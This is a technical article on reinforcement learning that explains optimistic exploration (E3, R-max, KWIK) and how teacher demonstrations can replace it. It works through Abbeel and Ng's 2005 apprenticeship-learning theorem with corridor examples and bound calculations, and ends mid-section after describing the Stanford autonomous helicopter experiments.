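# Teacher demonstrations as a substitute for optimistic exploration in reinforcement learning

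## How a learner explores an unknown environment by optimism

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the learner, improves its behavior by taking actions and receiving numerical rewards. The learner usually does not know at first how its environment responds to its actions, so it has to find out by acting. Since the late 1990s, theorists have had algorithms that provably do this in a reasonable amount of time. Most rely on optimism: the learner plans as if actions it has not tried would bring high rewards, so it tries them. A teacher who demonstrates the task or answers questions about it can supply much of the same knowledge without the learner having to explore for it. How much exploration a teacher can replace depends on what exploration achieves, which is easiest to see without a teacher.

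### A robot in a corridor

A robot starts in cell 1 of a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. The cells are the states, and in each one the robot has two actions, left and right. An action moves it one cell in the chosen direction with probability 0.9 and, because its wheels sometimes slip, leaves it where it is with probability 0.1. These are the transition probabilities. A wall at each end stops the robot from going further. The robot receives a reward of 1 for each step it spends in cell 1, 10 for each step in cell 5, and nothing in the cells between. The episode ends after ten steps (the horizon), and somebody carries the robot back to cell 1 (a reset). The states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards together make up a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how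 the robot got there.

A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, and its value is the total reward it collects on average from a given start. "Always left" has a value of 10 from cell 1. "Always right" takes the robot to cell 5 after an average of between four and five steps, and its value is about 57. If the learner knew the transition probabilities and rewards, it could compute the best policy by working backwards from the last step. Instead, it has only a model, its current estimate of both, which it builds by counting. For example, if "right" moved the robot in 17 of 20 tries, the learner estimates that probability as 0.85.

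Suppose the learner is greedy, meaning it always follows the policy that looks best in its model, and the model assigns zero to anything it has no data on. On the first step it happens to press left and receives a reward of 1. The model now values that action at 1 per step and the other nine state-action pairs at zero, so the learner keeps pressing left in this and every later episode. No observation contradicts the model, because it correctly predicts the result of pressing left in cell 1. The model is wrong about cell 5, which the robot never visits. A single step to the right would not correct this error, since it would only show that cell 2 gives no reward.

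An obvious remedy, pressing a random button now and then, works in a short corridor but can fail badly in a long one. The reference entry *Efficient Reinforcement Learning* gives a theorem about chains of states in which every action but one sends the learner back to the beginning and the reward lies at the far end. With probability at least one half, a mostly greedy learner that occasionally acts at random needs on the order of A^S explorations, where A is the number of actions and S the number of states. In a 20-cell corridor where pressing left always returns the robot to cell 1, nineteen random presses in a row all go right only about once in 524,000 attempts, even if the wheels never slip.

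### E3 and R-max

The greedy learner has no record of where its model is unreliable and no reason to go there. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) supplied both with an algorithm named E3 (Explicit Explore or Exploit). In an unfamiliar state, the learner takes the action it has tried least often there. A state counts as known once the learner has tried every action there often enough for accurate estimates. The learner then builds a reduced model, with the known states plus one extra state representing all the others, and solves two planning problems on it. The exploitation policy collects as much reward as possible when the extra state gives no reward. The exploration policy is the one most likely to reach the extra state. If the exploitation policy comes close enough to the best possible return, the learner follows it. Otherwise, it follows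 the exploration policy.

One of the two must succeed, which can be shown by splitting the return of the best policy over T steps into the part from runs that stay among known states and the part from runs that leave them. If no policy confined to the known states gets within α of the best return, the runs that leave must contribute at least α. No run can return more than a maximum G, so the runs that leave have a probability of at least α/G, and the planner can find a policy that leaves at least that often. Every exit adds data about an unfamiliar state. Since there are finitely many states and each needs a limited number of visits, the learner cannot keep exiting forever.

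*R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) combines the two planning problems into one. Its model starts by assuming that every state-action pair gives the highest possible reward, R_max, and leads to a fictitious state that gives R_max for ever. Once the learner has tried a pair a fixed number of times, the observed frequencies replace these assumptions. The learner always follows the best policy in the current model. In the corridor, the model soon predicts the true reward of 1 a step for pressing left in cell 1 but still predicts 10 for pressing right, so the robot goes right. The same thing happens in each cell until it reaches cell 5. Along the way it also presses left many times in cells 2, 3 and 4, because the model predicts 10 a step for those pairs too until the robot has tried them enough times.

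Optimism was already a familiar trick when Brafman and Tennenholtz wrote, and their contribution was to justify it. Let p be the probability that the learner's current policy meets an unknown pair within T steps. On runs that meet none, the fictitious environment and the real one pay the same, so the policy's average reward per step differs between them by at most p·R_max. The fictitious average is at least as high as the real optimum, because the model never undervalues anything. Hence

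real average ≥ optimum − p·R_max.

Either p is small and the learner is already doing nearly as well as possible, or p is large and it is about to learn something. The learner doesn't need to know which case it is in. The argument treats the model as if it were exact for the known pairs, and a Simulation Lemma, which Kearns and Singh also use in a slightly different form, bounds the resulting error. If every transition probability in the model is within ε/(S·T·R_max) of the true value, the model's estimate of any policy's T-step average is off by at most ε.

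Theorists often describe such results as guaranteeing "a polynomial number of suboptimal steps". *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Strehl, Li and Littman, 2009) makes this exact with a definition due to Kakade. A time step counts as suboptimal if the value of the learner's policy from the current state is more than ε below the best achievable from that state. An algorithm is PAC-MDP ("probably approximately correct in Markov decision processes") if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of such steps stays below some polynomial in the number of states S, the number of actions A, 1/ε, 1/δ and 1/(1 − γ). The discount factor γ multiplies a reward t steps away by γ^t, so roughly the next 1/(1 − γ) steps matter. The paper's bound for R-max, ignoring logarithmic factors, is S²A/(ε³(1 − γ)⁶). Doubling the number of states multiplies this bound by four, but squares A^S, the number of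 deterministic stationary policies.

The definition is more lenient than it sounds. As Strehl and colleagues point out, it does not limit when the poor steps happen or how poor they are. It also compares the learner only with the best that anyone could do from the learner's current state, so a robot that has driven down a stairwell may count as optimal while lying at the bottom. Brafman and Tennenholtz observe that a learner can find out what to do in a state only if it can visit that state many times, and they consider their results interesting mainly where every state remains reachable from every other. Environments with traps, which researchers began to study in earnest in 2019, lack that property.

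### Predictors that can answer "I don't know"

E3 and R-max learn about each state separately. In a large environment, the learner has to generalise from states it has seen to states it has not, and visit counts no longer show which predictions are reliable. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, isolated the property that the proofs need and named it KWIK, after the title. In KWIK, as in the older mistake-bound model that Littlestone introduced in 1987, an adversary chooses the inputs. This assumption is strong, but it suits reinforcement learning because the learner's own behaviour determines which states come next, and no fixed distribution describes them.

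| | KWIK learner | Mistake-bound learner |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted answers | A prediction or "I don't know" | A prediction, every time |
| Inaccurate predictions | None, except with probability at most δ | At most a bounded number |
| "I don't know" answers | At most a bounded number | None |
| When it sees the correct output | After "I don't know", possibly with noise | After a mistake |

Learning how often the wheels slip is a simple KWIK problem. The learner can answer "I don't know" (1/(2ε²))·ln(2/δ) times, average what it observes, and predict that average from then on. The estimate is then within ε of the true probability, with probability at least 1 − δ. For an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, this takes 185 tries.

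Any KWIK learner becomes a mistake-bound learner if it guesses wherever it would have said "I don't know". Converting a mistake-bound learner into a KWIK learner can lead to exponentially many "I don't know" answers. Suppose that an action works only when a certain subset of n switches is on. A mistake-bound learner can predict failure by default. Each unexpected success rules out at least one candidate switch, so it makes at most n + 1 mistakes. A KWIK learner is not allowed to guess and learns very little from failures, so it may need on the order of 2^(n/2) "I don't know" answers. *Generalizing Apprenticeship Learning across Hypothesis Classes* (Walsh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2010) illustrates the gap with a combination lock, which a learner may try exponentially many times alone but can open after one demonstration.

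Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison, in *Blending Autonomous Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning*, describe how a learner can turn "I don't know" into optimism. The learner keeps one KWIK predictor for transitions and another for rewards. When the reward predictor returns "I don't know", the planner assumes a reward of R_max. When the transition predictor does, the planner assumes a move to a fictitious state that gives R_max forever. The resulting plan leads the learner to the parts of the environment it cannot yet predict, and each visit supplies a missing example, so the bound on "I don't know" outputs also bounds exploration. Li and colleagues give an example with three routes through a graph, where the cost of each edge depends on its known features and on hidden weights. A greedy learner takes the middle route, which costs 13, and fits weights that agree with everything it has seen. Those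 weights predict a cost of 14 for both other routes, so it keeps taking the middle one, although the top route actually costs 12. A KWIK learner detects that it cannot work out the cost of one kind of edge on the top route from any combination of past observations. It provisionally sets that cost to zero, takes the top route in the second episode, and can then predict the cost of every edge.

A mistake-bound predictor always gives a prediction, even for untried actions, so it leaves no gaps for the learner to fill with optimistic guesses. If it predicts by default that an untried action will fail, a learner on its own never tries that action, and the corridor problem returns.

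### Danger and the number of trials

An optimistic learner seeks out states where it has little data, and in a physical system the data may be scarce because people have avoided those states. Abbeel and Ng (2005), in *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, objected to E3 and related algorithms on this ground. They argued that such an algorithm would have to fly an autonomous helicopter into parts of the state space that end in a crash, and that in a chemical plant it might well cause an explosion. They had lost a helicopter themselves when a pilot moved the control sticks through their extreme ranges to find the machine's limits, and the rotor head broke apart in mid-air. Because a human was flying, the accident illustrates the danger of aggressive exploration but does not test E3. PAC-MDP bounds limit the number of poor steps, not the damage they do, so such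 a crash would count as no more than a few poor steps.

Optimistic exploration is also slow. In the original R-max proof, the learner must try each action in each state (4·S·T·R_max/ε)³ times before the pair counts as known. For the corridor, with five cells, ten steps, a top reward of 10 and ε set to 1, that is eight billion tries per pair. The number is so large mostly because the proof is loose, but R-max has also disappointed in practice. Rao and Whiteson, who proposed a variant called V-max in 2012, blamed the early phase, when R-max explores each state at random until it has confident estimates there.

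The theoretical bounds have since become much tighter. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, gives the number of episodes needed to find a policy within ε of the best as S·A·H³/ε², up to logarithmic factors, where H is the horizon and rewards lie between 0 and 1. Optimistic planning achieves this rate, with bonuses that reflect the uncertainty of each estimate. In the corridor, with rewards rescaled and ε again at 1, the formula gives 10,000 episodes before constants and logarithms. This progress took two decades. According to *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an earlier optimistic method had a regret (the reward lost over time, here compared with the best policy) that was too large by a factor of at least H√S, about 22 in the corridor. Later work reached S·A·H³/ε² without additional start-up episodes, according to *Optimal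 Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

The same expression is also a lower bound, up to logarithmic factors, on the worst-case regret of any learner that relies on its own trials in an environment of a given size. Instead of using optimism, a learner can draw one model at random from those its data leave plausible, follow the best policy for that model, and draw again in the next episode. *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that this method matches the best leading rate of regret, up to logarithms. Substantially reducing worst-case regret therefore requires information beyond the learner's own trials, such as a teacher's demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng proved that after enough demonstrations a learner can match its teacher with greedy policies alone.

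### Copying actions, inferring rewards and learning a model

Researchers have used demonstrations in several ways, with different guarantees. Behaviour cloning uses supervised learning to fit a policy directly to the recorded states and actions, and it needs neither rewards nor a model of the environment. If the teacher steers the robot to cell 5 but always turns back once at cell 3 before going on, the policy reproduces that detour. Abbeel and Ng note that this approach has worked in many applications but generally lacks strong performance guarantees.

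Inverse reinforcement learning uses the same recording to infer which rewards would explain the teacher's behaviour. Abbeel and Ng studied this problem in 2004, assuming that the learner already knew the transition probabilities.

The learners described below usually know the rewards or can observe them, but they don't know how the environment responds to their actions. Abbeel and Ng's 2005 algorithm receives the reward function in advance, while in Walsh and colleagues' 2010 protocol the teacher's trace includes the reward at each step. From the teacher's detour, such a learner finds out that moving right usually advances the robot by one cell and that cell 5 gives a reward of 10. It then plans a direct route to cell 5 and collects more reward than the teacher did.

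## 2005: greedy control after a demonstration

If a greedy learner's model overvalues a policy, the learner tries it, collects less reward than predicted, and gains data that correct the error. If the model undervalues a policy, the learner may never try it, and the error can last for ever, as it does for the robot that keeps pressing left. Optimistic algorithms avoid this by never undervaluing any policy. A learner that only needs to do as well as its teacher just has to avoid undervaluing the teacher's policy, and recordings of the teacher supply the data for that. Abbeel and Ng based an algorithm on this asymmetry and proved that it needs no deliberate exploration.

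### The algorithm

The learner knows the states, actions, rewards, horizon H and distribution of start states, but not the transition probabilities, which Abbeel and Ng consider the hardest part of a task to write down in advance. It also receives a tolerance α, the amount by which the value of its final policy may fall short of the teacher's.

1. The teacher performs the task N_T times. The learner records the states and actions, and averages the total rewards to estimate the teacher's value.
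2. The learner estimates the transition probabilities from all the data it has so far. With finitely many states, it uses the observed frequencies.
3. It computes a policy whose value in this model is within α/8 of the best possible there.
4. It runs that policy k times in the real environment, averages the total rewards and records what happened.
5. If the average is no more than α/2 below the teacher's, the learner stops and keeps the policy. Otherwise it adds the test runs to its data and goes back to step 2.

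Suppose the robot in the corridor has a third button, dash, which moves it two cells to the right one time in ten and otherwise leaves it where it is. The teacher nearly always presses right, but once pressed dash in cell 1, and the robot happened to jump to cell 3. From this one observation, the learner estimates that dash always works. Assume also that in the learner's model, any untried action leaves the robot in place. The greedy plan is then to dash and press right, which has a value of about 69 in the model, compared with about 57 for the teacher. In the test, the robot spends most of its time stuck in cell 1 and collects only about 28 on average, so the plan fails. But if the test consisted of a thousand runs, the robot has now pressed dash about 6,500 times, and the success rate in the new model is close to one in ten. The next greedy plan is to press right from the start, which matches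 the teacher, so the algorithm stops.

Control engineers already worked in much the same way. They built a simulator from recorded data, designed a controller in it, and adjusted the simulator by hand if the controller failed on the real machine. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm makes this adjustment automatically by adding data from the failed test. Abbeel and Ng also thought the algorithm would be easier to justify to a client paying for the experiments, since each new policy is the learner's best attempt at the task rather than an expensive way of gathering data.

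### The theorem and the Simulation Lemma

Write V(π) for the value of a policy π in the real environment and V̂(π) for its value in the learner's current model. The teacher's policy is π_T. Abbeel and Ng's theorem states that if N_T and k are large enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ the algorithm stops after a limited number of iterations and returns a policy π with

V(π) ≥ V(π_T) − α.

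"Large enough" and "limited" both mean polynomial in 1/α, 1/δ, the horizon, the maximum reward R_max, and the numbers of states S and actions A. The theorem also covers a class of continuous systems with linear dynamics, which need a different proof.

The proof rests on a version of the Simulation Lemma that requires accuracy only where a policy actually goes. Suppose that for some set of state-action pairs the model's next-state probabilities are within a variational distance ε of the true ones. (Variational distance is half the sum of the absolute differences, so a model that puts the chance of slipping at 0.15 when it is really 0.10 is off by 0.05.) Suppose also that a real run of π stays inside this set with probability at least 1 − η. Then

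|V̂(π) − V(π)| ≤ H²·ε·R_max + η·H·R_max.

The first term comes from comparing runs of π in the model and in the real environment from the same start. At each step, at most a fraction ε of the probability goes to the wrong states. After t steps, the two distributions over states overlap by at least (1 − ε)^t ≥ 1 − tε, so the expected rewards at step t differ by at most tεR_max. Over H steps, these differences add up to at most H²εR_max. The second term covers the runs that leave the set. These have a probability of at most η, and each can change the total by about H·R_max.

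The overlap argument comes from *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024), which uses it to find the exact worst case. The usual proof for discounted rewards adds a new error of the same size at every step, even after the accumulated error in probability exceeds 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, known rewards between 0 and 1, and a variational distance of 0.05, the usual bound on the error in a policy's value is 495, although no policy can be worth more than 100. Lobel and Parr's bound is 83. The two bounds nearly agree when ε is very small, as it is in Abbeel and Ng's proof.

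### The proof for finitely many states

The proof first establishes that the model values the teacher's policy correctly and continues to do so in every later iteration. Call a state-action pair common if the teacher meets it in a single trial with probability at least η/(S·A). There are only S·A pairs, so the chance that a trial includes any uncommon pair is at most η. The learner therefore needs accurate estimates only for the common pairs. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average can stray from its expectation, shows that about

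(S²/(4ε²))·ln(S²/(δ′ε))

visits to a pair bring its estimate within ε of the truth, and keep it there, with probability 1 − δ′. A common pair turns up often enough that a polynomial number of teacher trials provides these visits.

It matters that the estimate stays accurate, because the learner keeps adding data from its own failed tests, and the policies in those tests depend on everything that happened earlier. In a finite environment this does no harm. Each time the robot presses right in cell 3, the outcome is a fresh draw from the same distribution, whichever policy brought it there. Abbeel and Ng set ε = α/(16H²R_max) and η = α/(16HR_max), so that each term of the Simulation Lemma is α/16. In every iteration, then,

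|V̂(π_T) − V(π_T)| ≤ α/8.

Now consider an iteration in which the test fails. The learner could have chosen the teacher's policy, and it chose π because π came within α/8 of the best value in the model. So

V̂(π) ≥ V̂(π_T) − α/8 ≥ V(π_T) − α/4.

In the real environment, however, the average reward for π was more than α/2 below the teacher's. With enough test runs, each of these two averages is within α/16 of the true value, so V(π) is below V(π_T) − 3α/8. Subtracting gives

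V̂(π) − V(π) > α/8.

The model overestimates the value of π by more than the Simulation Lemma allows for a policy that visits only well-modelled state-action pairs. A run of π therefore has a probability of at least α/(16HR_max) of reaching a pair whose estimate is off by more than ε.

Such pairs eventually run out. Each visit to a badly modelled pair adds an observation of it, and after the number of visits given by Hoeffding's inequality the pair is no longer badly modelled. There are S·A pairs, so the learner can make only a limited number of these visits, and every failed test has at least a fixed chance of using one up. This bounds the number of iterations by

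(32HR_max/α)·[ln(4/δ) + (64H⁴R_max²S³A/α²)·ln(64H²R_max·S³·A/(αδ))].

When a test succeeds, the policy's measured average is within α/2 of the teacher's. Each average may be off by up to α/16, so the policy's true value is at most 5α/8 below the teacher's, which is within the tolerance.

The argument has the same form as the one for R-max. In R-max, the chosen policy's value in the model was at least the real optimum, because the model was optimistic about everything the learner had not seen. With demonstrations, that value is at least the teacher's value minus α/4, because the model is accurate wherever the teacher usually goes. In both cases, if the policy's real performance falls well short of the bound, the learner has just visited something it had modelled badly. Demonstrations can therefore replace optimism, but the learner's performance is then guaranteed relative to the teacher rather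 than the best possible policy.

The learner still explores, but no longer on purpose. Every failed test has at least a minimum probability of taking it into parts of the environment that it models badly, and the proof depends on this.

### What the bound comes to in numbers

Abbeel and Ng give an explicit number of teacher trials that is sufficient for finitely many states:

N_T ≥ (4096·S³·A·H⁵·R_max³/α³)·ln(256·H²·R_max·S³·A/(δα)).

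A small example problem has 10 states, 2 actions, a horizon of 10 and a maximum reward of 1, with a tolerance of 1 and a failure probability of 0.05. A policy can collect a total reward of at most about 10, so the tolerance is about a tenth of that maximum.

| | Growth, ignoring logarithms and rewards | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher trials | S³·A·H⁵/α³ | 1.7 × 10¹³ |
| Iterations, at most | S³·A·H⁵/α³ | 8 × 10¹² |
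| Test runs in each iteration | H²/α² | 4.5 × 10⁵ |

The teacher would need about seventeen trillion trials, which would take about 540,000 years at one trial a second. A pair counts as common if the teacher meets it in one trial out of 3,200, and each common pair needs about 1.3 billion visits because its estimate has to be accurate to within 1/1,600. Multiplying 3,200 by 1.3 billion gives about four trillion trials, and a safety factor of four in the proof raises the total to about seventeen trillion.

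These numbers of trials are sufficient, but the proof doesn't show that a learner needs so many. Some of the excess comes from the visit count, which allows for every action leading to any of the ten states. If the learner knew that each action had only two possible outcomes, as in the corridor, the bound would fall by a factor of about 25. Adding up the drift in the Simulation Lemma exactly would reduce it by another factor of about three. The iteration bound also counts only one run's worth of data per iteration, although the learner makes 450,000 runs. Even so, the bound would remain far above any practical number of demonstrations.

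For a problem this small, the bound is also worse than trying every policy. With 10 states and 2 actions, there are only 1,024 policies that fix one action for each state. Running each about 2,600 times and keeping the best would find one within 1 of the best, with the same confidence, in fewer than three million runs and without a teacher. But each additional state doubles the number of policies, whereas doubling the number of states multiplies N_T by a little over eight. The theorem establishes polynomial growth, but its constants are not a practical estimate of how much demonstration is needed.

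Copying the teacher directly has a much better bound. In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) showed that if the teacher always takes the same action in the same state, a learner that copies N trials loses at most on the order of S·H²/N on average. In the example, that means about a thousand trials, up to a constant factor. The learner has the correct action for every recorded state, so its error rate is on the order of S/N. The factor H² arises because one error may leave it in unfamiliar states for the rest of the episode. They also proved that a learner given neither the rewards nor the transition probabilities cannot improve on this order in the worst case, even if it may ask the teacher for advice during N episodes of its own. If the learner is given the transition probabilities, another of their algorithms reduces the loss to at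 most the order of S·H^(3/2)/N for the same kind of teacher.

The analyses give a thousand trials for copying and seventeen trillion for Abbeel and Ng's method, but the first analysis is fairly tight and the second is loose, so the gap doesn't settle which method needs fewer trials to match the teacher. The methods also use different information. Abbeel and Ng's learner knows the rewards, so it can improve on a clumsy teacher, while a learner that copies reproduces the clumsiness.

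The theorem requires many demonstrations, which also limits how far it supports the claim that exploration is unnecessary. Shani, Zahavy and Mannor (2021), in *Online Apprenticeship Learning*, pointed out that the guarantee holds only when the number of demonstrations is on the order of 1/α³, and that the learner then needs on the order of 1/α⁵ runs of its own. With fewer demonstrations, the learner's model may be inaccurate even in states that the teacher visits. They studied a harder problem, in which the learner does not see the rewards and has to do about as well as the teacher under every reward function in a given set. Their algorithm gives the learner an optimistic bonus for uncertain actions. They tested it with and without the bonus in a small environment, averaging over 400 random seeds. The learner lost less reward with the bonus for every number of demonstrations they tried, even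 when they used the demonstrations to build the initial model.

The experiment measured reward lost during learning, not the quality of the final policy, and it did not test Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. It is still good evidence that optimism can help after a few demonstrations. The 2005 theorem applies only when the teacher has already provided plenty of data.

### What the teacher has to cover

The proof never uses the assumption that the teacher is good at the task. Abbeel and Ng note that it only needs the initial model to be accurate for at least one good policy. A few good demonstrations among many bad ones are enough, and so are bad demonstrations that happen to pass through the right states. For example, a teacher who takes the robot to cell 5, presses right once against the wall and then turns back collects only about 22 per episode. But the recordings show what pressing right does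 in all five cells, so the learner can work out that staying in cell 5 is worth about 57.

The algorithm as written does not guarantee this improvement, because it stops as soon as a test comes close to the teacher's result. If the teacher is poor, a mediocre policy could meet that standard. One remedy would be to stop only when the test result comes close to the value the model predicted. The same proof then applies with the good policy in the teacher's place, since any large gap between prediction and result still means that the learner has visited badly modelled pairs.

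*Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) discusses methods that learn from a fixed set of demonstrations, including a later helicopter system by Abbeel and colleagues, and describes the learner's performance as "heavily limited by the quality of the teacher's demonstrations". For Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, "coverage" is more accurate than "quality", because a skilled teacher who always takes the same narrow route may give the learner less useful data than a clumsy one who wanders.

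Poor coverage can greatly reduce the learner's return without violating the theorem. Suppose the teacher in the corridor presses left for ten steps and collects 10. The learner is given the rewards, including that a step in cell 5 earns ten times as much as a step in cell 1, but it has no data showing that pressing right would take the robot there. If its model treats untried actions as leaving the robot in place, no plan has a higher predicted return than pressing left. The learner tries that plan, collects 10, and stops. It matches the teacher but earns about 47 less per episode than it could have. More recordings of the same teacher would not help, because they would all show the robot pressing left in cell 1.

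The outcome depends on how the model treats untried actions, which the observed frequencies do not determine. If the model instead assumes that an untried action leads to each of the five cells with equal probability, the estimated value of pressing right is about 21. This assumption happens to be optimistic, so the greedy learner leaves cell 1 and starts to learn how the corridor works. The theorem holds under either assumption, so it does not guarantee that the learner will discover cell 5.

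*Optimistic Simulated Exploration as an Incentive for Real Exploration* (2009) made the same criticism in general terms, arguing that apprenticeship learning is not meant to propose promising new paths, so unexplored states stay out of the model. R-max would find cell 5 whatever the teacher did, but it would also try everything else.

### Repeatable tests and safe ones

The theorem also assumes that the learner can fail as often as it needs to. Every test begins from a fresh start state, and the learner runs each policy k times before judging it, so a robot that falls down a stairwell in one run has to be put back for the next. Like the PAC-MDP bounds, the theorem limits the number of failures but not the damage they do. The algorithm also has no rule against entering states where the model has little data. If it has seen a dangerous action only once and the outcome happened to be good, the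 greedy plan may rely on that action, as the robot relied on dash.

Abbeel and Ng's case for safety is empirical. They write that greedy policies "tend to be more benign" in practice, and report that none of the many dozens they had flown ever deliberately jerked the helicopter back and forth, as the human pilot had done before the rotor head broke. A plausible reason is that a policy optimized to fly well gains nothing by shaking the helicopter. The flight evidence is relevant, but it comes from one kind of aircraft, with skilled pilots providing the data.

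Ross and Bagnell (2012) stressed in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that the model must also be able to represent the real system. With finitely many states, a table of probabilities can always do this, provided the states contain everything that affects what happens next.

### Early reception

Abbeel and Ng's paper was on the programme of ICML (2005), a machine learning conference held in Bonn that August. A post titled *Apprenticeship Reinforcement Learning for Control*, on machine learning researcher John Langford's blog, discussed the paper. The post called the general idea of learning from an expert "very compelling", partly because people often learn this way, and linked to a picture of a helicopter from Ng's group flying upside down under computer control.

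It also raised the question of whether the learner could use less data if model estimation and policy computation were merged into one step. The learner computes an approximate policy from an approximate model, and a general principle in machine learning is to avoid such double approximation. In the finite-state proof, approximate planning uses only α/8 of the tolerance, so the guarantee still holds, but this does not settle whether a merged method would learn faster.

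The post also argued that teachers make much harder problems solvable, such as those that require one particular long sequence of actions. The point is sound, as the combination lock illustrates, but the 2005 theorem does not prove it. As Walsh and colleagues later remarked, a learner without a teacher can already learn environments with finitely many states in a polynomial number of steps. If the number of states grows exponentially, as it does for a lock with n switches and a state for every setting, Abbeel and Ng's bound on teacher trials does too, because it contains S³. For one demonstration to replace an exponential search, the learner must generalise across states, and Walsh and colleagues proved results of that kind in 2010.

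## 2005 to 2012: continuous dynamics and imperfect models

Describing a helicopter's position, orientation, velocity and rotation takes about twelve numbers. Dividing each into only ten intervals gives a trillion states, far too many for a learner to count transitions in each. The second half of Abbeel and Ng's 2005 paper proves their theorem for continuous systems, where the learner estimates the coefficients of a formula instead of filling in a table. A single observation then affects predictions in every state, which lets the learner generalise. But data from a failed test could therefore ruin the model in the states the teacher visits, and most of the proof deals with this danger.

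### The linear model

The state x and the control input u are now vectors, and the next state is

x_{t+1} = A·φ(x_t) + B·u_t + w_t.

The learner knows φ, which maps the state to a list of features. These can be non-linear, such as the square of a speed. It does not know the matrices A and B (A no longer denotes the number of actions). The last term is Gaussian noise with a known variance σ², independent from step to step. In the simplest case, a cart on a track, the next speed might be a times the present speed, plus b times the push, plus noise. The learner has to estimate only a and b, so it can use data from slow runs to predict how the cart behaves at high speed.

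The learner estimates the coefficients for each coordinate of the next state separately. Let y be the observed coordinate, z the features and controls together, and θ the coefficients. Regularised linear regression chooses the θ that minimises

Σ(y_i − θ·z_i)² + ‖θ‖²/κ².

The first term is the total squared prediction error. The second penalises large coefficients, which keeps the estimate stable when data are scarce. κ sets the strength of the penalty.

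The Simulation Lemma applies to errors in probabilities, whereas regression gives errors in predicted positions and speeds. Because the dynamics are noisy, a bound on the prediction error also gives a bound on the error in probabilities. If two predictions differ by a distance m and the noise level is σ, the variational distance between the resulting distributions is at most m/(σ√(2π)). For example, with a noise level of 0.1, a prediction that is off by 0.01 shifts at most 4% of the probability.

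### Why later data cannot spoil the model

The learner's data violate the textbook regression assumption that data points are independent draws from one distribution. Within a demonstration, each state depends on the one before, and the states at step 50 have a different distribution from those at step 1. The later data are even harder to describe, because the learner chooses its test policies using a model influenced by all the earlier noise. Abbeel and Ng avoid describing this process by letting an adversary choose every input after the demonstrations. The adversary knows the full past, but it can't control the noise and must choose each input before the noise occurs.

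The proof compares the true coefficients θ* with an inaccurate alternative θ, one with more than a small probability of making a sizeable error somewhere in a new run by the teacher. It has four steps.

1. After N_T demonstrations, θ has a larger total squared error than θ*, by a margin proportional to N_T. To prove this for dependent data, Abbeel and Ng follow the difference between the two errors from step to step. Once they subtract the expected change at each step, what remains is a martingale, a random process whose expected next value always equals its present one. Azuma's inequality shows that such a process is unlikely to drift far.
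2. The adversary now adds data. If the two predictions differ by d at the chosen input, the new observation adds d² + 2dw to the excess error of θ, where w is the noise. On average this is d², which is never negative, so no choice of input favours θ on average. Let Z be the total excess error on the later data. The quantity exp(−Z/(2σ²)) is then a martingale that starts at 1, and the optional stopping theorem implies that it reaches a value M with probability at most 1/M. The chance that θ ever gains a lead of size a therefore falls exponentially with a. For σ = 1 and a lead of 50, it is below one in 70 billion.
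3. To become the regression's estimate, θ would have to make up the whole margin from the demonstrations. The probability of this falls exponentially with N_T, however long the adversary continues.
4. There are infinitely many inaccurate θ. A finite grid of them comes close enough to all the others, and with enough demonstrations the failure probabilities on the grid add up to very little.

Every later model therefore remains accurate in the states the teacher usually visits, and gives a correct value for the teacher's policy. The proof must also show that the tests cannot keep failing. In a finite environment, the learner eventually runs out of badly modelled state-action pairs, but a continuous environment has infinitely many pairs. Abbeel and Ng use a result on online regression to show that the number of badly predicted steps grows roughly as √N over N iterations. Each failed test has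 at least a fixed chance of producing such a step, so N failures would produce a number proportional to N. This contradicts the √N growth once N is large enough, so the algorithm must stop before then. The required numbers of demonstrations and iterations are polynomial in the dimensions of the state and the controls, though the paper gives no explicit constants for this case.

### The Stanford helicopters

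*An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight* (Abbeel, Coates and colleagues, 2006) applied the procedure to a real 13-pound model helicopter. The helicopter flew four manoeuvres that no autonomous helicopter had completed before: a forward flip and a sideways roll at low speed, and two "funnels", in which it flies sideways around a circle, steeply pitched, with its tail or its nose towards the centre.

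For the flips and rolls, a pilot flew for five minutes, moving each of the four controls back and forth at a range of frequencies. The team used linear regression on these data to model how the helicopter's accelerations depend on its velocity, rotation and controls, and this first model was good enough. For the funnels, the pilot also demonstrated the manoeuvre itself, and the team tested and refitted the model twice. They report never needing more than three iterations, whereas the 2005 bound allows trillions even for an environment with ten states.

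The theorem explains only part of this success. All the data for the model came from upright flight, because the sensors were less accurate upside down, but the helicopter flew inverted for part of every flip. The model could predict inverted flight because its designers had described the forces relative to the helicopter's body, where orientation matters only through gravity. They also had to weight the 24 terms of the reward by hand.

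Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010), in *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, went on to fly whole airshows. They built a rough model from 20 minutes of flight, and the pilot then demonstrated each manoeuvre or airshow about ten times. An algorithm aligned the best five or so demonstrations in time and inferred the path the pilot had been aiming for. It also learned local corrections to the rough model, whose predictions of vertical acceleration were sometimes wrong by up to 3g. The helicopters flew loops, rolls and tic-tocs, in which the machine swings back and forth with its tail down like an inverted pendulum. They also landed 25 times with the engine off, without damage.

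On its first autonomous attempt at one airshow, the helicopter strayed from the intended path by 3.29 metres (root mean square). Refitting the model with data from autonomous flights reduced this to 1.75 metres. The pilot agreed that the controller flew better than the pilot had in the demonstrations. But the 2005 guarantee assumes that some setting of the coefficients makes the model exactly right, and Abbeel and colleagues conceded that this was "highly unlikely to hold true" for a helicopter. For example, their model left out the air that the rotor sets in motion, which strongly affects the flight.

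### When no available model is right

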